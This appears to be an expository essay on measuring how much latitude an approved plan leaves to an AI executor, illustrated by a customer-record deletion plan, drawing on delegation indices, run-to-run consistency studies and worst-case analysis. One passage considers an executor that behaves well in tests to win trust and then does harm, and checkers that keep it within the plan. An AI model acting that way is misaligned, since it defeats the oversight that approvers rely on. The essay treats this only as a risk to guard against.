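Bolton and Thrower mainly object that the constraint ratio ignores repetition. A law with a hundred time limits scores as less constrained than a law with one time limit and one reporting requirement, because the first has one kind of constraint and the second has two. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) gives a real case from the early European Economic Community. A regulation on transport prices let the Commission, which carries out Community law, postpone a deadline after consulting the Council, and impose penalties after consulting the member states. The index records one kind of constraint, consultation. If the drafters had dropped the duty to consult before imposing penalties, the Commission would have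 had more freedom, but the score would have been the same.

Franchino and colleagues prefer to divide the number of constraints, counting repeats, by the number of major provisions. They compared the two ratios on two sets of major EU laws, 158 from 1958–1993 and 276 from 1985–2016, using 12 kinds of constraint instead of 14. The correlation between the ratios was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. One directive has 551 provisions and 22 constraints of seven kinds. It scores 0.58 on variety (7 of 12), the highest in the data, and 0.04 on frequency (22 of 551).

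They are probably right that 0.04 is closer to the truth. But the frequency ratio depends on how many provisions the law has, so it has the same problem as with the 10,000 records. Franchino and colleagues consider this an advantage, since legislators choose the number of provisions. For an approver it's a disadvantage, because the system that wrote the plan also chose how many steps to divide it into.

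The index was also coded from summaries, which can misstate how much discretion a law gives. Bolton and Thrower read the full text of two laws with extreme scores. The index scores the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 as giving no discretion, yet the act let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move job vacancies from one agency to another whenever he thought it necessary. A 1961 appropriation for development projects in Latin America has the maximum score of 1, yet its text bans loans at excessive interest rates. Even a coder with the full text would have missed the ban, because the index counts only procedural constraints. In its report on the law, the committee also demanded a progress report every six months. Two cases, picked because they would show the problem most clearly, don't tell us how common such errors are. Still, an approver who reads a short summary of a long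 AI plan could overestimate or underestimate the discretion it leaves.

The index also gives all kinds of constraint the same weight. Suppose the company adds three constraints to Plan A: a deadline, a spending limit and a duty to consult the approver before deleting anything. Together they lower the score from 0.62 to 0.48, and each contributes equally, although only the duty to consult would protect the 5,000 customers. Franchino and colleagues acknowledge that constraints differ in strength but find them hard to weight in practice.

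Bolton and Thrower's own measure of discretion adds up the spending authority that Congress gives an agency each year and adjusts it by the number of pages of instructions on how to spend it. This is a version of weighting by stakes, and it works because every agency has a budget in the same currency. They tested whether the measure behaves as theory predicts, and in several cases it does. For example, agencies get more discretion when Congress and the president are ideologically aligned. Nobody seems to have given the decision share for AI plans a similar test, such as checking whether plans with higher scores surprise their approvers more often.

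#### Length as a measure

Other researchers measure how long a law is. According to Franchino and colleagues, Huber and Shipan reason that the longer of two statutes on the same topic is more likely to contain instructions, and the shorter one leaves more leeway. Measuring length takes little effort and requires no judgment about what counts as a delegation.

The evidence for using a law's length to measure the discretion it leaves is mixed. In Franchino and colleagues' data, EU laws with more provisions contain more constraints, but the correlation is 0.44 for constraints on national authorities and 0.16 for constraints on the Commission. Bolton and Thrower add that length may capture constraints but miss how much a law delegates, since a long law can delegate many powers.

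Length is a poor measure of strictness for the deletion plan. Plan B would look strictest because it includes the whole email, while Plan C needs only a few extra words to rule out the harmful readings. Length also fails the restriction test in reverse, because adding a permission such as "the archive server is also fine" would lengthen Plan A and make it look stricter.

#### Automated versions

Coding laws by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. Franchino and colleagues examined one such method, in which Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained 16 classifiers on provisions that Franchino had coded by hand. Each classifier estimates from a provision's wording whether it contains a particular kind of constraint on a particular actor. By the usual standard for such tools, five performed well, three moderately and eight poorly. The classifier for public hearings found every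 provision that the human coder had marked, and about seven in ten of the provisions it flagged were correct. It did well because drafters describe hearings in much the same words each time. Classifiers did worse where small differences in wording mattered, such as whether the executive must or may take an action.

Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, use a program that analyzes the grammar of each sentence in US state laws, rather than counting words, to identify who may or must do what. Franchino and colleagues built a similar system for EU laws. It looks for patterns such as an institution followed by "shall" and a verb like "inform" or "consult".

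They checked both approaches against a set of laws coded by hand:

| Constraints on | Correlation with hand coding: grammar-based system | Correlation with hand coding: Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| The Commission | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The grammar-based system is better but still rough. Its correlation of 0.64 with the hand-coded counts means it accounts for about 41% of their variation. It also overcounts constraints. Franchino and colleagues suspect that human coders count "member states shall" as a constraint only when detailed rules follow it, and that no general rule of grammar can separate detailed from generic language.

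Some of this carries over to AI plans. Written coding rules and checks against hand coding would help anyone who scored plans by their open decisions, and the distinction between the powers a plan grants and the limits on their use is worth keeping. The automated tools carry over less well because they rely on the disciplined phrasing of legislation. A parser can extract very little from a plan step such as "clean up the old stuff."

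Procedural constraints may carry over even less. Political scientists distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for problems, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it waits for affected groups to complain. Fire alarm oversight works when an agency takes months to make a rule, which gives people time to object. An executor can delete 5,000 records in a second, so requiring it to report afterwards does little unless someone can still undo the damage.

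### Counting the decisions a coding agent makes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest attempt to count decisions in AI work, uses records of finished sessions instead of plans. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcript of each session, listed all the "meaningful decisions" in it, and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

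On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per user message when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

There is no single overall share, since it would depend on how finely the model divided the work. Based on those averages, Claude would make 55% of the decisions in a session with equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, and 70% in a session with four execution decisions for every planning decision.

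Whether a decision counts as planning or execution is also a poor guide to its importance. In Plan A, the executor writes a query that selects every customer without a recent purchase. Writing the query would count as an execution decision because it is code, but the query determines whose records are removed. An approver who assumed that execution decisions were the 80% that were safe to delegate would have delegated the most important decision in the task.

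Anthropic points out that the classifications all depend on a model's reading of the transcript. They agree with a stronger reference model on a majority of sessions, but many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where the agent presumably makes a larger share of the decisions because nobody is present during the run. In addition, Anthropic was studying its own product. Even if every label is right, the percentages show who made each decision, but not which decisions a plan left open, which is what an approver wants to know. For example, a user who steps in halfway to correct the agent makes a decision that no plan had settled.

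### Decisions nobody listed

A model that reads a transcript can only list decisions that left some trace in it, and an approver can only list decisions that come to mind. Suppose the list has $m$ decisions, of which the plan leaves $k$ open, and the executor will also face $u$ consequential decisions that nobody listed. The plan almost certainly doesn't settle those, so the true share is

$$\frac{k+u}{m+u}$$

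The share with forgotten decisions counted is never lower than $k/m$, so leaving them out makes a plan look tighter than it is. Suppose a real version of Plan C didn't mention whether to delete the invoices attached to closed accounts, or whether to run the deletion while staff were using the database. Its share would be 2/6 instead of 0/4.

The number of forgotten decisions is probably not small. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models and found that each contained at least two assumptions, and 3.8 on average, that the request hadn't stated and the model hadn't reported. If all of these were consequential, which they surely aren't, a plan that settled four listed decisions but missed about four others would leave about 50% of the consequential decisions to execution, not zero. Similar omissions happen in office work. In an example from *Just Do It!?*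 (2025), a user asked an agent to share notes with someone they barely knew, and the agent left the sharing setting on its default of full access. The user probably never thought of the access level as a decision.

Testing the finished work doesn't reliably reveal these choices either. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) wrote 40 short programming tasks that each deliberately left one point unsettled, such as whether a function that returns the nth term counts from zero or from one, and prepared two correct-looking programs for each task that differed only on that point. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the same instructions. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two programs.

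Repeating runs is not a much better way to detect what a plan leaves undetermined. Mitsui cites Richter and Papadakis, who found that a model given an incomplete requirement tends to stick to one interpretation. If an executor reads "obsolete" the same way in every run, comparing the runs won't reveal that the word has another meaning.

Reviewing the instructions instead of the result makes unsettled points much easier to find. Mitsui asked a model to review ten of the tasks three times each. The model named the point Mitsui had deliberately left unsettled in 4 of 30 reviews when it reviewed the finished code, tests and requirement together, and in all 30 when it reviewed only the requirement. But the typical requirement-only review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points listed concerned the one Mitsui had planted. An approver who got such a list for every plan might soon stop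 reading it.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that puts such questions to the programmer during design, stores the answers in an editable list, and turns each one into tests for the agent's code. A small trial with 14 programmers suggested that this kept programmer and agent in agreement.

Mitsui's method filters the list by running code. For each named point, a model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only at that point, then looks for an input that makes them give different results. If it finds such an input, a person sees both results and picks one, and that choice becomes a test for the real program. With each of two models, the method found such an input for 92.5% of the planted points. The resulting tests captured the intended decision for 85% of them with one model and 90% with the other.

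The same procedure would suit the deletion plan quite well. A tool could run two versions of the deletion on a copy of the table, one for closed accounts and one that also includes flagged duplicates, and show the approver the 200 customers who appear in only one set of results. The approver wouldn't need to have noticed that "obsolete" was vague, but a person or a tool would still have to suggest the second version. That may be harder for real plans, which may have dozens of interacting ambiguities, while Mitsui's tasks each had one planted in a few lines of instructions. The procedure also needs a copy to test on, which is easy to make for a database and much harder for a negotiation with a supplier.

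## How much results vary from run to run

An approver can have the executor carry out a plan many times and compare the results, without reasoning through every choice the plan leaves open. Large differences would show that the plan leaves something important to the executor.

Each run has to start in identical conditions, so the approver restores the same copy of the database every time. They then throw out the non-compliant runs and record the results of the rest. For the deletion plan, the result $x_i$ is the number of customers whose records run $i$ wrongly deleted. If $n$ runs remain and their mean is $\bar{x}$, the variance is

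$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in customers. With the executor's tested habits, 2% of runs under Plans A and B wrongly delete 200 customers and the others delete none. The mean is 4 customers, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 200² = 784, and the standard deviation is 28 customers.

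| Executor | Plans A and B: mean | Plans A and B: standard deviation | Plan C: mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested habits | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Three readings equally likely | 1,733 | 2,311 | 0 |

The ranking is sensible in both rows. The wording of the notice doesn't affect the number of lost customers, so variance passes the harmless-variety test. Variance also responds to disasters that the executor causes. If 1% of runs switched from the harmless reading to the one that deletes 5,000 customers, the standard deviation would rise from 28 to 498, while the entropy would barely change.

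But the standard deviation for Plans A and B is about eighty times higher in the second row, although the plans are the same. That difference comes from the executor, so variance fails the trust test.

The standard deviation also fails the restriction test. Suppose an executor always deletes every customer who hasn't bought anything lately. It deletes 5,000 customers in every run, so the standard deviation is zero. If the company bans that reading of the plan and the executor then picks evenly between the other two, the mean falls to 100 but the standard deviation rises to 100. So the approver needs to look at the mean as well.

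Throwing out non-compliant runs can also distort the score. Suppose the executor skipped the backup in half of the runs where it deleted flagged duplicates. Removing those runs would lower the standard deviation from 28 to 20, because the risky reading would appear in only about 1% of the remaining runs. An approver who sees many discarded runs should check whether those runs have something in common.

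### How consistently agents act

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models do 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. One such task was finding a contact and sending them a message. The agents used ten simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input, so every difference came from the models. The agents worked from short requests without an approved plan, so they had more freedom than most executors of an approved plan would.

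Yagubyan measured agreement between runs in two ways. Sequence agreement compares the order in which two runs called their tools:

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If one run backs up, deletes and notifies, and another does the same but also checks the table before deleting, the distance is 1 and the agreement is 3/4. Argument agreement is the number of inputs the two runs share at the same step, divided by the number of distinct inputs in either. Two notices with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct inputs, so their argument agreement is 1/2.

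Averaged over all pairs of runs, sequence agreement was 0.87 and argument agreement was 0.69. The final written answers were identical less than 5% of the time. Of the pairs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most deviations by comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run. However, even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so most divergences had to come early.

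Sequence agreement predicted success, with agents getting 90.2% of runs right where it was at least 0.90 and 61.2% where it was lower. Argument agreement did not predict success (a correlation of 0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. The evidence is thin, since the published p-values imply that the analysis covered about 75 of the 114 combinations of model and task.

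The conclusion would be badly wrong for the deletion plan. Sequence agreement would be 1 under all three plans, as the phase scores were, because the danger is entirely in one argument, the database query. Argument agreement doesn't help much either, because the varied notices would make Plan C look less consistent than Plan B.

### Consistent actions and consistent results

The models Yagubyan tested date from 2024 and 2025. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times per task on a set of general research questions and a set of customer-service cases, and scored the consistency of results and of actions separately.

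For results, they take the share $\hat{p}$ of a task's runs that succeeded and compute

$$C = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

The consistency score for outcomes is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With only five runs, the score overstates how consistent erratic agents are, since one that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average. Two other measures compare the actions in two runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions.

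The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. Consistency of results was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models have more ways of solving a task. If so, a more capable executor could use more of the freedom that the same plan leaves.

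Consistent results can still be bad. If success means that no customer was wrongly deleted, the executor with the tested habits scores 0.92 on this formula, while an executor that deletes 5,000 customers every time scores 1. *GraphACM* (2026) reports that agents acted very consistently on some tasks they never solved. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can behave the same way each time on one task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks. For example, an executor that always reads "obsolete" the same way in this plan might read it differently in another.

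Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that did the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its runs would still score 0.99.

#### Measuring disagreement by meaning

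Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, ask whether two runs' actions mean the same thing. A language classifier gives each pair of actions a distance $d$ of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The score is the expected total distance between two independent runs from the same starting point:

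$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, d(a_t,a'_t)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later steps less weight.

This suits the deletion plan fairly well. With the tested habits, two runs choose different readings of "obsolete" 3.9% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Plans A and B both score 0.035, and Plan C scores 0 if the classifier treats all polite notices as equivalent. But the distance never exceeds 1, so losing 200 customers counts the same as losing 5,000.

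Abichandani and colleagues also used the score as a training signal. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, training reduced the variation in performance relative to the mean, by as much as 50.5%. Part of this reduction may come from a higher mean, since the models also made more progress on their tasks in all eight combinations. For an approver, this means training can make an executor look more tightly controlled even when the plan hasn't changed.

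#### How often repeated results agree

Some studies find that results usually repeat. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect conditions attached to what a tool returns, such as a download link's expiry time. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random, 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task were "perfectly deterministic" over three runs. Most of the variation was in eight tasks with features such as tight deadlines or limits on the number of requests.

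The figure probably refers to whether the runs passed or failed, not whether the agents took identical actions. A model that fails every time would then count as perfectly repeatable. Three matching results are also weak evidence of stability, because an agent that randomly failed one run in twenty would produce them 86% of the time.

*WatchPoint* (2026) finds somewhat less agreement between runs, for web-development agents, than Wang and colleagues do. Two runs of one model at temperature zero disagreed on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%. Three runs have more chances to disagree, so the equivalent figure for three runs is 1.5 times as high, or about 17%, compared with 13.4% for Wang and colleagues.

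Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent fully repeatable, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can still change the model's output. One different word early in a run can change what the agent does later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, finds that variance is highest on complex tasks that involve several applications, where runs have more chances to diverge.

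Benchmark averages hide much of the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that a benchmark's pass rate changes by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run researchers use. The change can be this small even when many tasks flip between success and failure, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. As Huang and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task has the same average as one that succeeds every time on a third of the tasks. An approver deciding on one plan can't rely on results from other tasks to offset a failure.

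### The effect of ambiguous instructions

Four of Yagubyan's tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Argument agreement was 0.52 on these tasks compared with 0.72 on the others, and sequence agreement was 0.79 compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that clear instructions matter more for consistency than the choice of model.

That conclusion comes from comparing two statistics on different scales. On a common scale, vagueness and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in argument agreement. The vague tasks were also different tasks from the others, so something other than vagueness may have caused the differences in results.

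In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by clarifying the instructions for the same tasks. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer tasks, and ran each task three times with the original and the clarified instructions.

| Model | Succeeded in all three runs: original | Succeeded in all three runs: clarified |
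|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The clarified instructions were based on the program that scored the tasks, so the agents could learn from them what the scorer would check. This raised both the average success rate and consistency. The gap between the average success rate and the rate of success in all three runs narrowed for GPT-5 and Claude but widened for Kimi, from 15 to 17 percentage points. Clearer instructions therefore mostly helped Kimi succeed more often rather than more consistently.

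They also ran an experiment that resembles the approver's situation. For three smaller models, the agent wrote a high-level plan once and reused it in every run, with the randomness in word choice turned off.

| Model | Succeeded in all three runs: normal settings | Randomness off | Randomness off, same plan reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
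| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Reusing the plan helped Qwen recover what it had lost when the randomness was removed, made almost no difference to OpenCUA and hurt UI-TARS. A fixed plan evidently doesn't guarantee repeatable results. The plans may have been too general to settle the choices that mattered, or may have committed the agents to a poor approach. Plans that drew on the successes and failures of earlier runs worked better for GPT-5 and Kimi, but made Claude less reliable at first.

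### Separating the executor from its environment

Results can also vary because the environment changes between runs. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that researchers can't attribute a wrong result to the model unless they compare models under fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) says that the testing software's timeouts and retry rules also cause variation.

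The simplest remedy is to freeze everything except the executor. Yagubyan's simulated tools do this, and so does the simulated clock that Wang and colleagues use to make deadlines fall at the same point in every run. Freezing everything is harder when the executor works on live systems. The approver can then test the plan on several different snapshots of the environment, with several runs on each. If $X$ is the result and $e$ the environment, the law of total variance splits the total exactly:

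$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid e)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid e]\big)$$

The first term is the average variance within an environment, which comes from the executor. The second is the variance of the averages across environments. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same identity to separate scoring noise from real differences between AI-made artifacts.

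Suppose the number of customers wrongly flagged as duplicates is 100 on half of all days and 300 on the others. Under Plan B, with the tested habits, the executor's term is 980 and the environment's is 4. Another plan requires the executor to delete closed accounts and every flagged duplicate. The executor doesn't choose which records to delete, so its term is 0, but the environment's term is 10,000. An approver who looked only at the total would think this plan left about ten times as much to the executor as Plan B.

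Under Plan B, the true value of the environment's term is 4, but with ten runs per snapshot, chance differences between the snapshot averages would add about 98 to the estimate. The approver has to correct for this by subtracting the executor's variance divided by the number of runs per snapshot.

The split can also attribute variation to the environment when the plan left the choice to the executor. For example, an executor might delete only closed accounts when the table is in alphabetical order, but also delete the flagged duplicates when the table is in date order. Its behavior never varies within one snapshot, so the formula attributes all the variation to the environment. To catch this, the approver can test snapshots that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and attribute any difference between their results to the executor. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried cosmetic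 changes of this kind, Claude's rate of success in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while the drop for GPT-5 was not statistically significant and Kimi hardly changed.

One can also replay the executor's recorded actions without running the executor, so any difference in the results must come from the environment. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a system that tests car infotainment screens and replays recorded actions to check whether a software update has changed how the screens respond.

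Finally, scoring can add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether agents succeeded. Judging the same recorded runs three times gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Repeating the whole experiment gave 1.21 and 0.70, so the judge may account for much of the apparent variation between runs. Outcomes that a database query can count, such as deleted customers, avoid this problem.

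### Habit and constraint

Even a perfectly controlled experiment measures only what this executor does. In tests, it always sends the backup to the internal store under Plans A, B and C, although only Plan C requires this. Identical runs can therefore result from either a rule in the plan or the executor's default behavior.

Changing something that shouldn't matter can expose some habits. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions in five equivalent ways and found that many models were sensitive to the wording, although most handled deliberate tool failures well. An approver could reword a plan in the same way. If the executor then starts using the outside store, its earlier consistency came from habit. If nothing changes, the approver still doesn't know whether the behavior is a habit, because a habit can survive rewording.

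A habit can also disappear when the company updates its executor. On Wang and colleagues' unchanged tasks, GPT-5 passed 71% of runs, GPT-5.1 49% and GPT-5.2 75%. The researchers say these versions share a pretrained base and differ only in later training. A variance score from last month's executor may be a poor guide to this month's, even if nobody has edited the plan.

### Choices that never appear in tests

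Rare choices pose the biggest problem for this method. Suppose the executor never uses the reading that deletes 5,000 customers in $n$ independent test runs. If its true probability were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and $p$ is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 100 clean runs, $p$ is about 3%, so the expected loss could be as high as about 150 customers per run.

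| Test runs without the choice | Probability it could still have | Expected customers lost per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3,158 |
| 5 | 45% | 2,254 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,294 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 148 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |

The first three rows match the numbers of repeats in the experiments of Wang, Rabanser, Yagubyan and their colleagues. Those numbers are reasonable for averages over many tasks, but too small to learn much about one plan. The executor uses the flagged-duplicates reading in 2% of runs, so it would not appear at all in 82% of ten-run experiments, and the variance measured in those experiments would be exactly zero.

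Repeated use increases the risk. If the company ran Plan B every week for a year and the true probability were 3% per run, the chance of losing the 5,000 customers at least once would be about 79%. Relying on the limit also means assuming that the executor behaves in real work as it does in tests, and that the approver has worked out how bad the unseen choice could be.

The company would need about 15,000 test runs without a bad one to bring the upper limit below one customer per run, and it would have to repeat them whenever the executor changed. Adding the three words "closed accounts only" to the plan rules out the loss for any executor that follows it.

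## The best and worst results a plan permits

Repeated tests show what an executor tends to do, but an approver may also want to know how badly a run could end if the executor did something new. The approver can work that out from the plan, by finding the compliant run that ends best and the one that ends worst. If $C$ is the compliant set and $v(x)$ is the value the approver places on the outcome of run $x$, the range of plan $P$ is

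$$R(P) = \max_{x \in C} v(x) - \min_{x \in C} v(x)$$

Plans A and B each have a range of 5,000 wrongly deleted customers, because their best runs delete only closed accounts and their worst runs delete everyone who hasn't bought anything in two years. Plan C has a range of 0. The formula doesn't include the executor's habits, so the 98% record doesn't affect the range.

The range passes all four tests. Removing runs can't widen the gap between the best and worst results, and the 1,000 notices don't affect it. Allowing the no-recent-purchase reading in a plan that had only the two milder ones raises the range from 200 to 5,000 but adds only 0.58 bits to the size of the compliant set. The approver has to trust the list of options and the model of what each one does, but not the executor.

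The approver should look at the worst result as well as the range, because a plan with a range of 0 can still be bad. For example, a plan that explicitly calls for deleting everyone without a recent purchase leaves nothing open, so its range is 0, but it loses 5,000 customers every time.

### When the executor's motives are in doubt

The worst result a plan permits limits the damage any executor can do while following the plan, whatever the executor wants. The limit still holds if the company later replaces the executor. It is useful when the approver suspects that an executor behaves well in tests to win trust but would do harm when it mattered, because the approver then can't rely on the executor's test record or any score based on it.

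An executor trying to do harm may not follow the plan, so the limit is only as strong as whatever keeps the executor within the plan, such as a checker that blocks forbidden actions. The limit also depends on the closed reading, because under the open reading Plan C also has a range of 5,000.

The range's main weakness is that it barely distinguishes one open-ended plan from another. The plan "reply to this week's customer emails" permits a reply that promises a customer free service for life, so its worst compliant run is terrible. The same is true of "improve customer retention" and "tidy up the website". All three plans get enormous scores, so the approver can't tell from the range which is riskiest.

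Some plans have no worst result. If the executor may refund up to $50 per complaint, with no limit on the number of complaints, the possible loss has no upper limit, even though each refund is capped. Capping total refunds at $10,000 would limit the loss.

The range also includes unexpectedly good results. A plan for an advertising campaign may have a wide range mainly because the campaign could do very well. An approver who worries only about harm can measure the worst result against a reference point, such as what would happen if the executor did nothing.

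### Three ways to value a loosely ordered plan

Planning researchers faced a version of this question with partial-order plans. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) consider worlds in which actions sometimes fail, and value a fully ordered plan by its probability of reaching the goal. Each order that a partial-order plan permits has its own probability, so they define three possible values for the plan: the highest of these probabilities (optimistic), the lowest (pessimistic) and the mean (average).

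Their example is a plan for building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. The plan has three digging steps and two building steps, and its constraints permit two sequences:

| Sequence | Probability of a castle |
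|---|---|
| dig, dig, dig, build, build | 0.656 |
| dig, dig, build, dig, build | 0.672 |

The optimistic value is 0.672 and the pessimistic value is 0.656. The average is 0.661, because the individual steps can be arranged in six ways and four of them give the worse sequence. Counting each sequence once would give 0.664, so the average depends on which runs count as different.

Littman and colleagues average over chance events before they compare orders. Any single attempt either produces a castle or doesn't, so comparing individual runs would give every plan a range of 1, even one that fixed every step. When chance affects the result, the range should therefore compare different ways of carrying out the plan, using each one's average result over events the executor doesn't control. This comparison still requires no trust in the executor.

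Their orders are fixed before the work starts, so they understate how much a real executor can affect the result. Suppose it looks at the beach after two digs. If it builds at once when there is a moat and digs again when there isn't, the probability of a castle rises to 0.680. If it does the opposite, the probability falls to 0.648. Seeing what has happened roughly doubles the gap between best and worst, from 0.016 to 0.031.

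Plans A and B have an optimistic result of 0 lost customers, a pessimistic result of 5,000, and an average of 1,733 if the three readings are weighted equally. For Plan C, all three results are 0. Unlike flex, the pessimistic result also reveals when a plan allows the deletion to happen before the backup.

### How hard it is to find the worst case

The deletion plan has so few options that anyone can check them all. A plan with 20 steps in any order has about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer that checked a million per second would need some 77,000 years. Littman and colleagues show that no clever shortcut is likely to work for every plan. Their results for "flat" domains, where someone has listed every possible state of the world, are:

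| Question | Complexity | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Does one fixed order beat a given threshold? | PL-complete | Quick to answer |
| Does the best order beat it? | NP-complete | One good order proves "yes", but finding it may take impractically long |
| Does the worst order beat it? | co-NP-complete | One bad order proves "no", but there is no known short proof of "yes" |
| Does the average beat it? | PP-complete | There is no known short proof either way |

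The proofs turn a logical formula into a plan with two steps for each variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false. The two steps can run in either order, and the simulated world ignores the second. Choosing an order therefore means choosing a value for every variable, and 30 variables give about a billion combinations. The simulated world then picks one of the formula's conditions at random and checks whether the chosen values meet it. Some order is certain to succeed only if some combination meets every condition. A method that quickly found the best order for any plan would therefore quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

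In the proof for the pessimistic value, the goal is failure, so every order has some chance of reaching it only if no combination of values meets every condition. Computing the average requires something like counting, because one must determine whether more than half of all combinations meet every condition.

The pessimistic row matters most to an approver. A critic who finds one compliant run that loses 5,000 customers has shown that the plan is dangerous, and anyone can confirm it quickly. Failing to find such a run after a week of searching does not show that the plan is safe.

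This doesn't mean that checking is hopeless. The results describe the hardest plans, and many real ones are easier:

- If choices don't affect one another, the approver can find the worst option for each one separately and add up the damage. For Plan A, that means looking at 3 + 2 + 1,000 options instead of 6,000 runs.
- If the executor can observe the state of the world, what can still happen depends on that state and on which steps remain, but not on the order of the completed ones. The approver can work backward from the end, which for 20 steps means about a million sets of remaining steps for each state.
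- The approver often needs only a safe overestimate. If the executor's database account can delete at most 500 records, no compliant run can wrongly delete more than 500, and nobody has to search for the worst one.

Real systems also have too many states to list. Thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe about a billion states. When the world is described by such facts instead of a list of states, Littman and colleagues show that evaluating even one fixed order becomes PP-complete. The pessimistic question becomes even harder, but the average question stays in the same class as evaluating one order. Littman and colleagues don't analyze approximate methods, but they cite strong negative results on approximation and some practical successes with simulation.

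### How many outcomes the executor can choose between

The range depends on only two runs, the best and the worst. A different measure, from research on animals and robots, captures how many distinguishable outcomes the executor can steer toward. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a general measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. One clue was the board game Othello, where players with more available moves do better on average. But counting moves isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

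They borrowed a solution from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A channel takes an input $X$ and delivers an output $Y$, possibly garbled. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average amount that the output reveals about the input, in bits. It depends on how often the sender uses each input, and the channel capacity is the highest value that any pattern of use can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

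Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor readings as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive.

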